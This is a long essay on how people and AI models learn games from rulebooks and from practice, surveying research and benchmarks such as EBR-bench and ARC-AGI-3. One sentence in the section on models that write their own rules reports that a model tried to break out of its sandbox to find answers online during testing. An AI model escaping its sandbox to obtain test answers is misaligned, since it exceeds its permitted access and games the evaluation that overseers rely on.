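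The standard method presses untried buttons first and scores the buttons much as Monte Carlo tree search scores moves. The researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion weights, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran the game 64 times and compared the model's calculations with the true scores.

The model's reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time, but when it did, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it worked out that it should press a button it had never tried, but instead pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, which Schmied and colleagues call a greedy choice. (This figure is 64% in the paper's introduction.)

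This looks a lot like goal neglect, since the model had the right answer and did something else. But the cause may be different, because a person who neglects a rule can say that it slipped her mind, whereas the model had just written the answer down. The model also had no general difficulty using what it knew about the buttons. When the researchers had every button pressed once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to the best possible results. Its main weakness was in trying new things, even when it had reasoned that it should.

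Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote out its reasoning and chose an action, and the training made the reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards more likely. It also penalised answers that contained no valid action. Both models collected more reward after training. The 2-billion-weight model also tried 12% more of the buttons, and more still when it earned a bonus for pressing one it hadn't tried.

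The same training helped the smallest model at tic-tac-toe. Its average result against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game (−0.95) to drawing (0). It needed a list of the legal moves to do this well.

The paper describes these gains as a narrowing of the gap between knowing and doing. They are less direct evidence of that than the button test, because the researchers measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model but trained only the smaller ones. Better reasoning could also explain the better play. Since the models improved by playing, the tic-tac-toe result reflects practice as well as a greater tendency to use knowledge they already had.

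Writing out the reasoning helped the models, despite the gap. With ten buttons, models that answered without reasoning first tried only about a quarter of them, while the two larger models tried about 65% when they did reason first. Doubling the smallest model's room to reason during training brought it up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter model. Ryle thought that a skilled player doesn't need to recite principles before acting, though a novice may benefit from them, and in this respect the models were more like novices.

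Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues say that larger models need testing too. Studies of 2026 models give only indirect evidence, because they didn't ask the models to state the best move separately from playing it. They still suggest that the leading models have much less of this problem. Opus-5 could hardly have gained so much from reading the rules of the *Witness* puzzles without acting on them. GPT-6 Astra made near-perfect decisions in the card games by Shadarevian and colleagues, so it can rarely have reasoned correctly and then made a bad move. It had a list of legal moves, though, so the result doesn't show whether it would have kept to the rules without one. Small models still struggle, like those that left their stars unspent in Lucca's strategy game.

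## What practice adds to reading

Someone can read the rules of chess and play a legal, purposeful game the same evening, but becoming a master takes thousands of hours. Psychologists have tried to explain what changes during those hours. AI researchers have built programs that learn only by playing, and have recently begun to test whether language models improve when they play a game repeatedly.

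### From stated rules to automatic play

In his influential 1982 paper *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, the psychologist John R. Anderson argued that people first store instructions as facts and act on them using general procedures that look up each fact and apply it. A beginner who wants to move a knight recalls that it goes two squares in one direction and one to the side, counts the squares, and checks that none of her own pieces is on the last one. This is slow, and keeping the rule in mind throughout leaves her less room to think about her opponent's threats.

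Practice changes this in two ways. *Composition* merges steps that regularly follow each other, so counting and turning become a single step. *Proceduralization* builds the fact into the procedure, so the player no longer has to recall it. She ends up with a rule like "if my knight is here and I want to attack that square, move it there". Anderson called the combination *knowledge compilation*, after the compilers that translate a programmer's text into code a machine can run directly. He saw it in geometry students, who at first recited a postulate to themselves while matching it to the diagram, and later simply applied it. Compilation would also explain why people neglect instructions most when a task is new, since compiled rules no longer compete for room in memory.

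Compiled skills seem to be narrow. In 1987 Jean McKendree and Anderson reported that people who practised working out what short pieces of code would do got much better at it but improved little at writing such code. William Chase and Herbert Simon had found something similar in chess in 1973. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could replace far more of the pieces from memory than a beginner, but the advantage disappeared when the pieces stood on random squares.

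A language model with fixed weights cannot compile anything in this sense. However often it plays, the rules and any notes it makes remain text in its input that it has to interpret again each time.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, went further than Anderson. They described stages of skill in a 1980 report for the US Air Force and gave the best-known version in their 1986 book, *Mind over Machine*.

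| Stage | How the player decides | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules that ignore the situation | Trades pieces whenever the point values favour it |
| Advanced beginner | Also notices features learned from examples | Recognises a weakened king's side |
| Competent | Chooses a plan and ignores what doesn't matter to it | Gives up material for an attack on the king |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Senses that an attack is due and calculates how to start it |
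| Expert | Sees at once what to do | Plays a strong move in seconds |

Anderson's expert still has rules, in compiled form. The Dreyfus brothers thought an expert normally uses none and instead responds to a position based on its resemblance to earlier ones. As evidence, they had Julio Kaplan, an international master, add up numbers he heard at about one per second while he played chess at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests he was not reasoning his way to each move, although the test covered only one player in very fast games. In 2012 Jerad Moxley and colleagues asked chess players for the first move that came to mind and then let them think for longer. Even the stronger players chose better moves after thinking, so experts do not rely on intuition alone.

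If the Dreyfus brothers are right, learning from a manual is the wrong place to look for general intelligence, because following stated rules is what novices do, and human intelligence at its best is the intuition that comes later. But that intuition covers only the field in which the expert has practised, as Chase and Simon's experiment with random chess positions shows. An expert at one game is still a novice at the next, and has to rely on whatever abilities she used to learn the first.

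### Falling returns

The first hours of practice bring the largest improvements. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom collected results from many tasks, including reading inverted text and playing a solitaire card game, and found that one formula fitted most of them:

T = a × N^(−b)

Here T is the time a person needs on attempt N, a is the time for the first attempt, and b is how fast the person improves. If the first attempt takes 100 seconds and b is 0.4, the tenth takes about 40 seconds, the hundredth 16 and the thousandth 6. The formula may fit partly because the data are averaged across people. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote and colleagues showed that a different curve, which levels off sooner, usually fits individual learners better, though on that curve too each attempt saves less time than the one before.

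People also differ a lot in how much practice they need. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed chess players in Argentina and found that the quickest reached master level after about 3,000 hours and the slowest after more than 23,000.

General intelligence appears to explain only a little of the difference between strong players. In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined earlier studies of chess and found that fluid intelligence correlated with skill at 0.32 among unranked players and at 0.14 among ranked ones. The studies did not follow the same people over time, and ranked players may be more alike in intelligence to begin with, which would lower the second figure. Still, we would expect this pattern if general intelligence mattered most at the start. Both correlations are also well below the 0.57 between fluid intelligence and following new rules in the experiment with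 88 adults.

### The saxophone argument

In a 2025 essay about why he expected human-level AI to arrive later than many forecasters did, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that some skills cannot be passed on in writing. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. He imagined a different method, in which each student gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads these notes before trying to play. Patel thought nobody would ever learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

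Users of language models are in that teacher's position, because they can improve the instructions but not the model. Patel granted that a model can learn a good deal within a session. But it loses what it learned when the session ends, and a written summary often leaves out the details that mattered.

The saxophone example makes the argument look stronger than it is. Playing a saxophone requires control of breath, lips and fingers, which is hard to learn from a text. Skill at a board game lies in choosing moves rather than physically making them, and players can often write down their reasons.

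How much a reader can learn from notes also depends on the reader. A good clarinettist would get much more from written advice about the saxophone than a child who has never played an instrument would. A language model that has read about many games is closer to the clarinettist. As models improve, the same notes should help them more.

I think this is the best reply to Patel, but it doesn't fully refute the argument. People have written chess books for centuries, and nobody becomes a master just by reading them. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind taught four grandmasters some of the ideas of the chess program AlphaZero, but they used positions and the program's moves instead of an explanation in words. How much of the skill of playing a game can be written down in notes probably varies by game, and has to be measured.

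### AlphaZero and Amber Eye

Developers can avoid the problem of notes altogether by using self-play, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero in 2017. AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search then uses v in place of random simulated games, and chooses which move to examine next with this score:

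score = Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q, C, N and n mean the same as in the simpler version of the search. The new term P is the probability that the network gives the move, so the search spends most of its time on moves that look promising. After each game, training adjusts the weights to reduce

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log P

where z is the actual result, π is the share of its visits that the search gave to each move, and the sum runs over all legal moves. (The full formula also discourages large weights.) If the network rated a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the estimate. The second part pulls the network towards the moves that the search preferred. The next search then starts from better first impressions and finds better moves, which in turn improve the network.

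This resembles Anderson's compilation, since the program learns to judge quickly what it once had to work out slowly. But the program needs far more practice than people do. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to learn chess, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

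The skill a program gains from practice is tied to the rules it practised under. To see how nine variants of chess would play, DeepMind researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch on each one. Self-play can also leave weaknesses in a program's skill at the game it practised. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned through self-play. Their program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, using a strategy simple enough for human amateurs to copy.

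Similar methods now work on ordinary computers. *Amber Eye*, by a programmer who goes by 8e9f, describes a program that plays Slay the Spire, a computer game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting up a tower. Its neural network started with almost no knowledge of how the game works and learned from about 13.8 million games, played in a month on a desktop computer. At an hour per game, a person would need almost 1,600 years of nonstop play to complete that many.

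Amber Eye then won 90 of 100 games with one of the game's characters at the highest difficulty, including 19 in a row. It had no advance information about the outcomes of the game's random events, but it examined up to 262,000 positions per move, so its results reflect search as well as practice.

The contrast between reading and practice is even larger in Generals.io, an online strategy game whose rules take about a minute to learn. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes a program that reached first place on the game's ladder after 260 billion steps of training. It won 199 games and lost 70 against the two best human players. Paolini, Moreschini and colleagues report in *Learning to Play 7 Wonders Duel Without Human Supervision* that their program ZeusAI reached the level of top players in a modern board game and discovered both known and new strategies.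 None of these programs could use a manual, so a program can master a complicated game without that ability.

### Language models in Slay the Spire and NetHack

Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark tests language models on the game that Amber Eye learned. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that the leading models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% at that setting. These high win rates do not extend to the hardest setting.

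| Player | Main preparation | Original game, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber Eye | 13.8 million games of self-play | 90% | – |
| Top human players | Long practice | about 85% | about 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General training | 20% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | General training | 17% | 35% |

The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. The language models have to find and click the right things on the screen, while Amber Eye controls the game through a modification that lets programs play it. Amber Eye also searches through a simulator and plays only one character. It has to beat an optional final boss, so the conditions for a win may also differ. On the other hand, the language models started with a lot of knowledge about the game, which came out nearly a decade ago. Epoch AI therefore tested the sequel, which launched in 2026, because models have less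 knowledge of it. However, Astra's higher win rate on the sequel mostly reflects an easier top difficulty setting.

Even so, the results fit the distinction between competence and mastery. General training, which includes much of what players have written about the game, is enough to win nearly every run at the base difficulty, but players who have practised the game itself still do far better at the hardest setting.

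NetHack, a notoriously deadly dungeon game, is harder to classify. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won it in September 2026, as far as he knows the first language model to do so. The model wrote its own harness, could look things up, even in the game's source code, and kept its memory in files. It nearly won on its first attempt and did win on its third. Self-play needs millions of attempts, so most of what the model knew must have come from reading. Because luck plays a large part in NetHack, three attempts are also too few to show whether the model learned anything between them.

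### EBR-bench: a rulebook and ten playthroughs

To separate reading from practice, a test has to give players the rules of an unfamiliar game and then let them play it repeatedly. Epoch AI's benchmark EBR-bench does this with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current set-up, in which one playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Players can complete up to 21 objectives, such as missions and notable events, but have to discover what these are.

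A model gets a shortened rulebook in its instructions and can open the full one, along with a glossary, a card database and a map. It plays ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and its score is the better of the last two. A run is much too long to fit into the model's input at once, so the software periodically replaces earlier material with a summary (*compaction*). Epoch AI encourages the model to keep notes in files, because details it doesn't write down may be lost. This is close to the situation in Patel's argument, except that the model writes the notes for itself.

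The first results came out in July 2026 under the title *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played up to 30 times each, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an experienced human player's 20 objectives. Epoch AI guessed that new human players would complete between 0 and 8 objectives in their first game, mostly towards the lower end, and that the models started out better than many of them. The newer models did somewhat better than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

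Their main weakness was in handling *fatigue*. In most games damage reduces a player's health, but in Earthborne Rangers it removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty, so the same cards serve as health, time and resources.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

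These figures fit a simple formula, if we assume that a deck of 24 cards loses one card per round anyway:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

A model that cut its fatigue from 2.1 to 1.05 would get almost 12 rounds per day instead of 7.7. An expert deals with dangerous animals and obstacles before going after an objective, but the models often went straight for the objective and took the damage throughout 30 playthroughs.

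The models also experimented too little. Before each playthrough, a player builds a deck, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. The main choices alone allow 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 types of deck. Each model used the same type in at least half of its learning playthroughs, and one used the same type in all of them. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter or a fifth as many decks as two older models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. Gemma 2 also experimented too little in the button game.

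#### The strategy guide

Epoch AI then tested whether better notes would help by giving models all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With this advice, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, but they still fell well short of the player who gave it. This supports Patel's side of the argument, at least for the models of that time.

Later in July, Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow for a high score. This version helped more, possibly because the steps specify most of the decisions that a model would have to make for itself in each position when following advice like "keep your fatigue low". Following such a list takes less understanding of the game, so the larger gain is weaker evidence that a model can learn to play well from advice.

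#### The human baseline

At first, the only human score came from the one experienced player. In July and August 2026, Epoch AI recruited 15 people, some of whom had played the game before. Two dropped out early. The participants played on a text-based website built on the same game engine and had the same information as the models. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus for high scores. They also had ten playthroughs, but could stop sooner if they announced in advance which two would count. The best result was all 21 objectives.

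Improvement is harder to measure in people than in models. Epoch AI can run a model once with ten playthroughs and once with only two, telling it in the two-playthrough run to score as high as possible from the start. The difference between the two results is the model's *learning score*, which is close to a practice gain. A person can't forget the game and start over, so for people Epoch AI subtracted the result of the first two playthroughs from that of the last two. People knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger, though the records show that they took those games seriously.

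#### One card

GPT-6 Astra did much better than any earlier model. Epoch AI reports that since Astra's release, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best person. However, a large part of Astra's improvement came from one card that lets the player avoid most of the trouble with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used this card, but not to its full effect. The best human participant had also relied on it.

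In September Epoch AI removed the card from the game and the reference files, arguing that the benchmark should measure how well a model learns the whole game, not whether it finds "one weird trick". That is reasonable for a benchmark that has to track many skills. But finding a strong combination that others have missed is also part of learning a game, and both Astra and the best human player did so within the rules. Removing the card also makes comparisons with people less fair, because the human participants were allowed to use it. It probably does little harm to comparisons between models, since several other models scored about the same with and without the card.

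#### The audit and the later gains

At the end of July, Generality Labs, an outside organisation, reviewed the first version of the benchmark. It found the game "extremely well constructed" but was less satisfied with it as a test of learning. Models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in them. It suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them many more playthroughs.

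Epoch AI declined most of this because it wants to know whether models manage their notes well without help. It tried 18 playthroughs instead of 10, but dropped the longer runs in September because the extra practice made little difference. But the auditors were right that the set-up matters. When Epoch AI changed how much text could build up before compaction, GPT-5.5's score moved by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives. That is about as much as the first strategy guide had added.

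At the time of the audit, learning scores were about zero or negative, but this had changed by October 2026. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. Epoch AI also found that more capable models took better notes. So the finding in the title of the July article no longer holds for the strongest models.

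These gains are the best evidence against a strong version of the saxophone argument. The models' weights did not change between playthroughs, so they could keep what they learned only in notes and summaries, and a useful part of it did carry over. But some of what carried over may have been information rather than skill. A player who has learned which events count as objectives and where they are on the map will score higher even if she handles fatigue no better than before, and those facts are easy to write down. Separate fatigue figures for the short and long runs would help show whether the models also got better at the game's tactics.

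### EdgeBench and the speed of learning

A benchmark of 134 long tasks, only eight of them games or simulators, gives a broader picture of how AI systems improve through experience. ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, let five models work on each task for 12 hours at a time. The others include software projects, scientific problems and mathematical proofs. Models could test their work as they went along and submit it for a score. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far followed this curve very closely:

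S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the highest score the model would reach, t_mid is the time needed to get halfway there, and β determines how steep the curve is. Suppose S_max is 60, t_mid is 2 hours and β is 1. The model scores 30 after 2 hours, 40 after 4 and 48 after 8, so each doubling of the time adds less than the one before. As with Heathcote's human learners, the smooth curve appears only in the average. On individual tasks, models stayed at the same level for hours, made sudden jumps and sometimes got worse.

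ByteDance Seed estimate that the learning speed of leading models has doubled about every three months. At that rate, models would learn 16 times as fast after a year. However, the estimate covers less than a year, because it uses models released since September 2025 and the paper appeared in July 2026.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved steadily in these tests but showed no improvement at Earthborne Rangers in the same month. One reason may be that the tests counted the best score so far, which can never fall and which even a player who learns nothing will sometimes beat by luck. That cannot be the whole explanation, because models did better when they worked continuously than when they started afresh several times. Models in these tests also kept their unfinished programs and proofs, and could add to them without becoming more skilled. In Earthborne Rangers, every playthrough starts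 from the beginning, and the player keeps only what it has learned.

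## Games that come without a manual

Most of the players described so far knew the rules before they made a move. On a rival view, the most revealing part of learning a game is working out its rules from the game itself, and a manual removes the need to do this.

A newcomer plays reverse tic-tac-toe on a screen that shows only an empty grid. She marks the three cells of the top row and sees a message that she has lost. She can't yet tell whether her mistake was completing the row, taking a corner or making a third mark. Someone with the rulebook would already know, but she has to find out by experimenting in her next games, for instance by making three marks that don't form a line.

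Some of the evidence fits this view. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat almost every game in *DiG-bench* once researchers told it the rules, and Opus-5 did far better on the *Witness* puzzles when it was told theirs. But the small Qwen model gained almost nothing from the same *Witness* rules, so finding the rules was not its only problem. A manual also gives away the hard part only when a game is easy for anyone who knows the rules. If software rejected every illegal move, a patient person could find out how chess pieces move fairly quickly, but she would still need years to play well.

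Some rules are also impossible to discover alone. A player can put any piece anywhere on a wooden chessboard, so she could experiment forever and not learn how a knight moves unless someone told her. Many of the rules adults follow, such as tax law, are more like the rules of chess than like those of a video game, which the software enforces.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark, built on the rival view, that uses games nobody explains. It applies the idea of François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the foundation, that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently someone acquires new skills.

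The 135 games each have several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which language models receive as text. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, sometimes with a short animation showing the result. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. The models are told only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to reply.

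The designers also removed most of the clues that a video game normally contains. The games have no letters or numbers, no pictures of things like keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and creatures that pursue goals. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

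The benchmark tests four abilities:

1. Exploration: trying actions to find out what they do.
2. Modelling: turning these observations into a game model that predicts what will happen next.
3. Goal-setting: deciding what to aim for without being told.
4. Planning and execution: finding a route to the goal, and changing it when something unexpected happens.

A good rulebook would supply most of what the first three abilities have to produce.

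#### The score

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a player takes with the number that people needed on their first attempt. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the testers ranked everyone who completed it by number of actions and took roughly the middle person as the baseline. Leaving aside a small bonus for beating the baseline, the formulas are

level score = (h / a)²

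game score = Σ (l × score on level l) / Σ l

Here h is the human baseline, a is the number of actions the AI took, and l is the level number, so later levels count for more. An unfinished level scores zero.

Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions and the AI takes 40. It scores (20/40)² = 25% for the level, because squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted actions. If this was the last of five levels and the AI matched the baseline on the other four, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15 = 75%. If it had never finished the last level, it would have scored 10/15, or 67%. The testers stop an AI that reaches five times the human number of actions. This has little effect on its score, since it could earn no more than 4% for the level by then.

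Only actions in the game count toward the score, so an AI can think for any length of time or run a thousand simulations between moves without losing points.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level, not that a typical person completes them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. A score near 100% is therefore well above what an average person achieves the first time they play.

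### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The foundation divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which are deliberately easier. It keeps 55 others for its competition and uses the remaining 55, the *semi-private set*, for its official tests of commercial models.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5% on the semi-private set. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings of the two models' play for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. According to a summary in Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the models often identified correctly what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it. Sometimes they mistook the game for a familiar one, or completed an early level without learning anything they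 could use in the next.

The table shows how quickly scores on the official tests then rose. The figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and from Faisal's account, in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), of the foundation's 4 December results.

| Release | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
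| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation's list doesn't include the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter. Smaller models still do badly. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.8%.

#### What the two harnesses keep

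The second column of scores exists because OpenAI complained. In July the company looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped solve open problems in mathematics, could hardly play simple puzzle games. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

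OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other replaces old material with a summary instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings of this kind if they are available to all users, but not harnesses made for the benchmark.

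The foundation now reports both kinds of result. Its Standard harness is the same for every model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. Neither gives the model any information about the games.

Memory accounts for only part of the progress since July. With the plain harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model is much better at discovering rules even when it has to rely on its notes. The adapter then adds about 36 points at the same reasoning effort.

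With the adapter, Astra's scores also varied little with the amount of reasoning, from 96.7% with none to 99.9% at the third-highest of the foundation's six settings. With the Standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). The foundation doesn't explain this, but a model without private reasoning may reason in its visible reply instead, which the harness keeps.

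ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness compares all models under the same conditions, and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, because the human testers, though they had no notepad, could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

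The foundation found that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. It had expected that AI systems would eventually solve the games but still need far more exploration than people.

#### How new the games are

These results mean less if the models had practised on similar games. The foundation believes that models had practised on puzzles similar to those in its two earlier benchmarks, which were static. While solving one of these benchmarks, Gemini 3 used its code for colours, although the model's instructions mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

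ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. In one check, they considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. The semi-private games also use many mechanics that the public ones don't. These precautions make it hard for developers to prepare a model for a particular game, but they don't prevent developers from training on thousands of invented games in the same format.

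Entries in the foundation's competition, which it scores on private games, scored lower than the leading commercial models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is a general intelligence, partly because the games are predictable and have fixed goals.

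### Players that write their own rulebook

Successful systems usually write down what they have discovered. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra invented a shorthand for each game. In one game, it recorded the controls as `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`, which lists where to click for each operation. It wrote a plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, a sequence of changes to two mechanisms identified by their colour numbers. Other notes recorded the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing.

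Other systems write the rules as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, introduced Schema, a harness that makes a model work like a physicist:

1. Decide what the objects in the picture are and which of their properties matter.
2. Write a program that predicts how each action changes them.
3. Check the predictions against everything seen so far, and correct the program when they are wrong.
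4. Use the program to plan, then act and watch for surprises.

With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 98.98% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35%, up from 13.3% with the official harness. Schema's scores are not comparable with those in the table above, because the public games are easier. Zeng and colleagues also replayed any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result.

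Models with access to a computer may write such programs without being asked. The developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of the game, but no advice on how to play. According to 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model wrote 269 programs while playing the 25 public games and scored 96.2%. It wrote screen-reading code in every game and search functions in 23, but a working simulator in only nine. In the same set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7%, and in seven of its 25 sessions it tried to break out of its sandbox to look for answers online.

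Rodionov tested whether writing the rules as a program helps by comparing four versions of one agent on the public games. All four could run code. The first only had to describe the rules in words, and the second had to keep them as a program. The third also had to simplify its program regularly, and the fourth had to simplify it and check that it reproduced every screen seen so far.

The fourth version performed best with every model, though sometimes only slightly, and used far more computing. Requiring a program without the checks did not clearly improve performance. With GPT-5.5, the agent that described the rules in words did better than the one that had to keep a program. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the agent that used words completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. That model came out after the public games, so its training data may have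 included material about them. Even so, an explicit program seems helpful to weaker models but not necessary for playing well.

### Two routes to a game model

A player that works out the rules and writes them down has something very like a rulebook. The programs in Schema also resemble the code world models that Murphy and colleagues had a language model write from a page of rules and five sample games. Both kinds of program predict the result of each move, both can be corrected when their predictions don't match the record of play, and a planner can use either to look ahead. In this sense, a player can get the same kind of game model by reading the rules or by discovering them.

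Under the Standard harness, Astra has to read even what it discovered itself, because its private reasoning disappears after each action and only its notes carry over to the next turn. It has to write a manual for itself and then play from it. The 36 points it gains with the adapter give a rough idea of how much is lost when it has to rely on notes. Dwarkesh Patel's saxophone argument is about this same loss.

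Reading the rules and discovering them can still produce different models of the same game. A rulebook normally covers situations that the player has not reached yet, whereas a discoverer can check her model only against what has happened so far. Rodionov notes that a program that passes his checks by reproducing every past screen may still be wrong about the next one. This caused serious problems in Aguilar Martín's experiment, where a program that had passed all its tests was missing a rare tie-break. A reader can also learn that something is fatal without first dying from it in the game. But a discoverer's rules describe what she has seen on the screen, so she doesn't have to work out which object a word refers to, as a reader of the Messenger manuals does.

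The routes also call for different abilities. A player with a manual has to understand the text and trust it when it conflicts with habit, while a player without one has to think of possible rules and choose actions that will tell them apart. Both then have to plan. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 could make reasonable progress in Earthborne Rangers with a rulebook, but scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that difference comes from the test harnesses, because Epoch AI let the model keep its own files while the ARC Prize Foundation deleted its reasoning. Still, the results show why a good score on one kind of test is weak evidence of ability on the other.

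### Can AI learn an unfamiliar video game?

In 2026 Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues argued that AI still cannot do what these results seem to show. Their target is the idea that victories in chess, Go and video games have brought machines close to human intelligence. NYU's summary of the argument goes through three kinds of system:

- Programs that learn by trial and error become experts only at what they practised on.
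- Planning programs are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't provide.
- Language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games. When they succeed at famous ones, they usually depend on software that someone has built for that game.

Togelius and colleagues think language models fail because they learn from text rather than from sequences of play and have no good way to build up knowledge over a long period. They conclude that a system able to learn any new game in tens of hours would probably need a new design. They add that a system unable to cope with a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world.

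The claim about language models was consistent with the March scores, which were under 1%, but it no longer holds for turn-based games on a grid. The leading models discover the rules of these games and play them more efficiently than most people do on a first attempt. They don't need software built for each game. The Provider Adapter consists of general settings, and Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% even without it.

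The point about simulation has also weakened, because a model can now write its own simulator while it plays. Togelius and colleagues describe programming as one more game, with clear rules and quick feedback, that AI has mastered because it trained on so much code. That may be right, but programming also helps a model learn other games. It is less clear how far the method extends, because a modern three-dimensional game is harder to reproduce in a short program than a grid with 16 colours and predictable rules.

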